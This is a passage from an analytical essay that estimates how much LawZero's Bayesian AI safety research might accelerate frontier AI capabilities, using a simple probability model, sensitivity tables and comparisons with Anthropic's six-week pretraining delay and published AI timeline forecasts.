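The low value of p reflects the lack of a public trained Predictor. The high value is easier to defend for smaller pieces of the research, such as FlowRL's loss or OPINE-World's Bayesian component, which both improved results in experiments. Even for those, a 50% chance of working in frontier agents is generous.

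The evidence on *a* is mixed. Companies took years to adopt human feedback, but several released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's. A high value of *a* therefore makes sense only if someone first demonstrates a clear gain.

The value of s is the easiest to set too high. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, raising the rate of progress by 3% requires an extra 8% of efficiency every year, and raising it by 10% requires an extra 28%. None of the experiments on calibration or causal knowledge shows a Bayesian method producing such yearly gains for a frontier agent, so the high case needs a method that keeps getting more useful as developers build on it.

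The values of L come from the earlier guesses, which ranged from almost nothing for honest-confidence rewards to one or two years for a full Predictor. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives some indirect evidence. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American companies' lead. So working things out alone may take roughly twice as long as following, though these gaps also reflect China's shortage of chips and cover far more than a single method.

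Starting from the middle case of 0.8 days and changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | With its low value | With its high value |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.3 days | 1.6 days |
| a | 0.4 days | 1.2 days |
| s | 0.3 days | 2.7 days |
| L | 0.5 days | 1.1 days |

No single change brings the expected gain to three days. The largest uncertainty is in s, which varies tenfold, while L varies only twofold. But this range for L leaves out the possibility that developers are about to find the same thing themselves, which would make the gain close to zero whatever the other inputs.

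Slow adoption also reduces the gain. If developers spend 180 days testing the method before they use it, only 90 days of the middle case's lag remain, and the expected gain falls to 0.27 days.

AI research agents could shorten the replacement lag much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. LawZero plans to show its first products the same year. If such AI cut the lag to 30 days, the high case would fall from 11 days to less than one.

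The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for regulating AI companies, assumes that devoting 25% of computing to published safety research would advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5% directly to capabilities. This is a modeling assumption, but few people have put any number on this kind of spillover.

LawZero's yearly budget might be 1.4% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. One fifth of that is 0.28%. If progress rises in proportion to spending, three years of funding would bring agents forward by:

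0.0028 × 1,096 = 3.1 days

Measured against four companies of that size, the estimated speedup is about 0.8 days, which happens to match the middle case. A speedup of several weeks would require quite different assumptions about spillover.

### Why a six-week delay might cost only two or three days

Anthropic's recent decision to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, gives a sense of scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled this as delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

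The figure is probably small mainly because of how the project's model measures ability. As *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* explains, the model multiplies all the computing ever used for training by the efficiency of today's software. If training stops but research continues, ability keeps rising. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that software accounts for most of the progress in most of the simulations.

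The loss also fades. Suppose software efficiency grows tenfold a year, roughly the current rate according to *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, and accumulated training compute grows fourfold. Stopping all training for six weeks leaves the accumulated total 15% lower than it would have been, a setback of about 16 days. If training then returns to its old schedule, the missing computing becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total:

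| Time since the pause began | Shortfall in training compute | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 15% | 16 days |
| 1 year | 4% | 4 days |
| 18 months | 2% | 2 days |

This is much simpler than the project's simulations, but it shows how six weeks can turn into a few days. Also, Anthropic is delaying only pretraining, so it can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's history suggests that a company can make a lot of progress without better pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that the company's measure of pretraining quality barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. But pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a delay may matter more now than it would have in 2024. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as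 a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) still consider a limit on pretraining less effective than other ways of slowing AI down.

The model wrongly applies each new method to all past training, as if a discovery in December could improve a training run from January. A company has to do more computing to benefit from a new method. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* corrects for this and finds that cutting a company's research computing tenfold would make progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Under the original method, the same cut would at most roughly halve the rate of progress.

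*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further in the same direction. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments that need computing, so halving the growth of computing also halves the growth of agents' time horizons. Stopping the growth of computing for six weeks would delay agents' progress by about six weeks. Anthropic's delay doesn't stop that growth, since the company can use the chips for experiments, but the comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of model.

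The 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, and the project warned that many inputs were intuitive guesses. The difference between two runs of the same model can vary less than either date, but "two to three days" is not a measurement. If Naam is right that such forecasts exaggerate progress on real work, a given amount of progress takes longer than the model assumes, and the delay would be longer too.

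Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay differently. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Both views can be right, since a company could lose its lead over a rival in six weeks even if the delay hardly changes when the first dangerous system appears.

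By this measure, the middle case is worth about a third of Anthropic's delay and the high case about four times as much. It is hard to believe that a small outside group's expected effect on the frontier would be four times that of a leading developer postponing its main training run. But the comparison is not quite fair to the material claim, because a Bayesian method is software, and the model gives a pretraining delay little weight because it gives software so much.

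Changes that affect AI's own research have a much larger effect. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop others. If it did so throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects full automation of that research to come about two weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The high case gives a speedup of about that size if the method works and developers adopt it. A method that helped agents choose better experiments could therefore matter more than one that made pretraining cheaper.

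### Common errors

The speedup s is the change in how fast frontier agents improve at everything. FlowRL's best mathematics score was 12% higher than the next-best method's, but this does not make s equal to 0.12, because the score measures a one-off improvement in a small, 32-billion-parameter model on one kind of task. Even a large gain on a test can save little time, as when other developers overtook OPINE-World within a month.

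Another mistake is to give one group credit for its whole field. If all research on calibration and causal models raises the rate of progress by 3%, and LawZero does a fifth of that research, LawZero's s is 0.6%. This cuts the middle case from 0.8 days to 0.16, or about four hours. Even that may be too much credit, because other researchers would probably do some of the work if LawZero didn't exist.

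Counting the same obstacle in both p and a makes the estimate too low. Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working in small models, a 50% chance of still working at full scale if it does, and an 80% chance of adoption if it works at full scale. The combined chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Someone might set p at 0.25 to account for scale, then cut a to 0.4 because developers worry that the method won't scale. The product would then be 0.1, half the correct value. Defining a as the chance of adoption given that the method works in frontier agents avoids this error.

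Multiplying average adoption by average s can also give too low an estimate, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that helps a lot. Suppose s is equally likely to be 0.01, with 10% adoption, or 0.1, with 90% adoption. The average of a × s is 0.0455, but multiplying the averages gives 0.0275, about 40% too low.

Leaving out rare large effects can matter more than any of these. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the research produces something as important as reinforcement learning for reasoning, which doubles the rate of progress for a year before anyone finds an equivalent. An s this large requires the correction for the faster rate, which gives a lead of 365 / 2, or about 182 days. One percent of that is 1.8 days, more than twice the entire middle-case estimate. Unusual research is more likely than mainstream research to have such an effect, because fewer people are close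 to finding the same thing. But anyone can get a large total by inventing a small chance of a huge effect, so it helps to state that chance separately.

People also tend to pick inputs that suit their work. A researcher who wants companies to adopt Scientist AI has an incentive to choose a high s when describing its benefits and a low s when asked whether it speeds up agents. Critics who want the research to stop have the opposite incentive. Writing down one set of inputs before multiplying, and using it for both questions, makes it harder to do this by accident.

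### A proof, a data format and a training objective

Bengio and colleagues make separate arguments for the Predictor's accuracy and for its safety, and developers could use some of the results without the others. The inputs below are again illustrations:

| Output | p | a | s | L | Expected gain | Gain if it works and developers adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety proof | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 365 | 2 hours | 9 hours |
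| Data format | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 540 | 1.1 days | 27 days |
| Training objective | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 90 | 0.6 days | 2.7 days |

A proof that a system is unlikely to be dangerous doesn't make it better at anything, so s is close to zero. s could be slightly positive if the guarantee helped companies sell agents, or negative if developers gave up useful training methods to keep the guarantee.

Converting ordinary text into attributed claims could have the largest effect of the three, because its values of s and L are the highest. Its value of a is low because a full test requires converting an enormous amount of text, but LawZero's planned release of its software would raise it. If the new format gave only a one-off improvement, most of the 27 days would disappear once other developers had an equivalent.

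A new training objective is much easier to try, which raises a but keeps L short, because other groups can test similar objectives just as easily. To produce a lead of weeks, an objective would have to be easy to use but hard for others to think of, or work so well that even a 90-day lag made a large difference. With that lag, a two-week lead would require s to be about 0.18, nearly twice the value in the high case.
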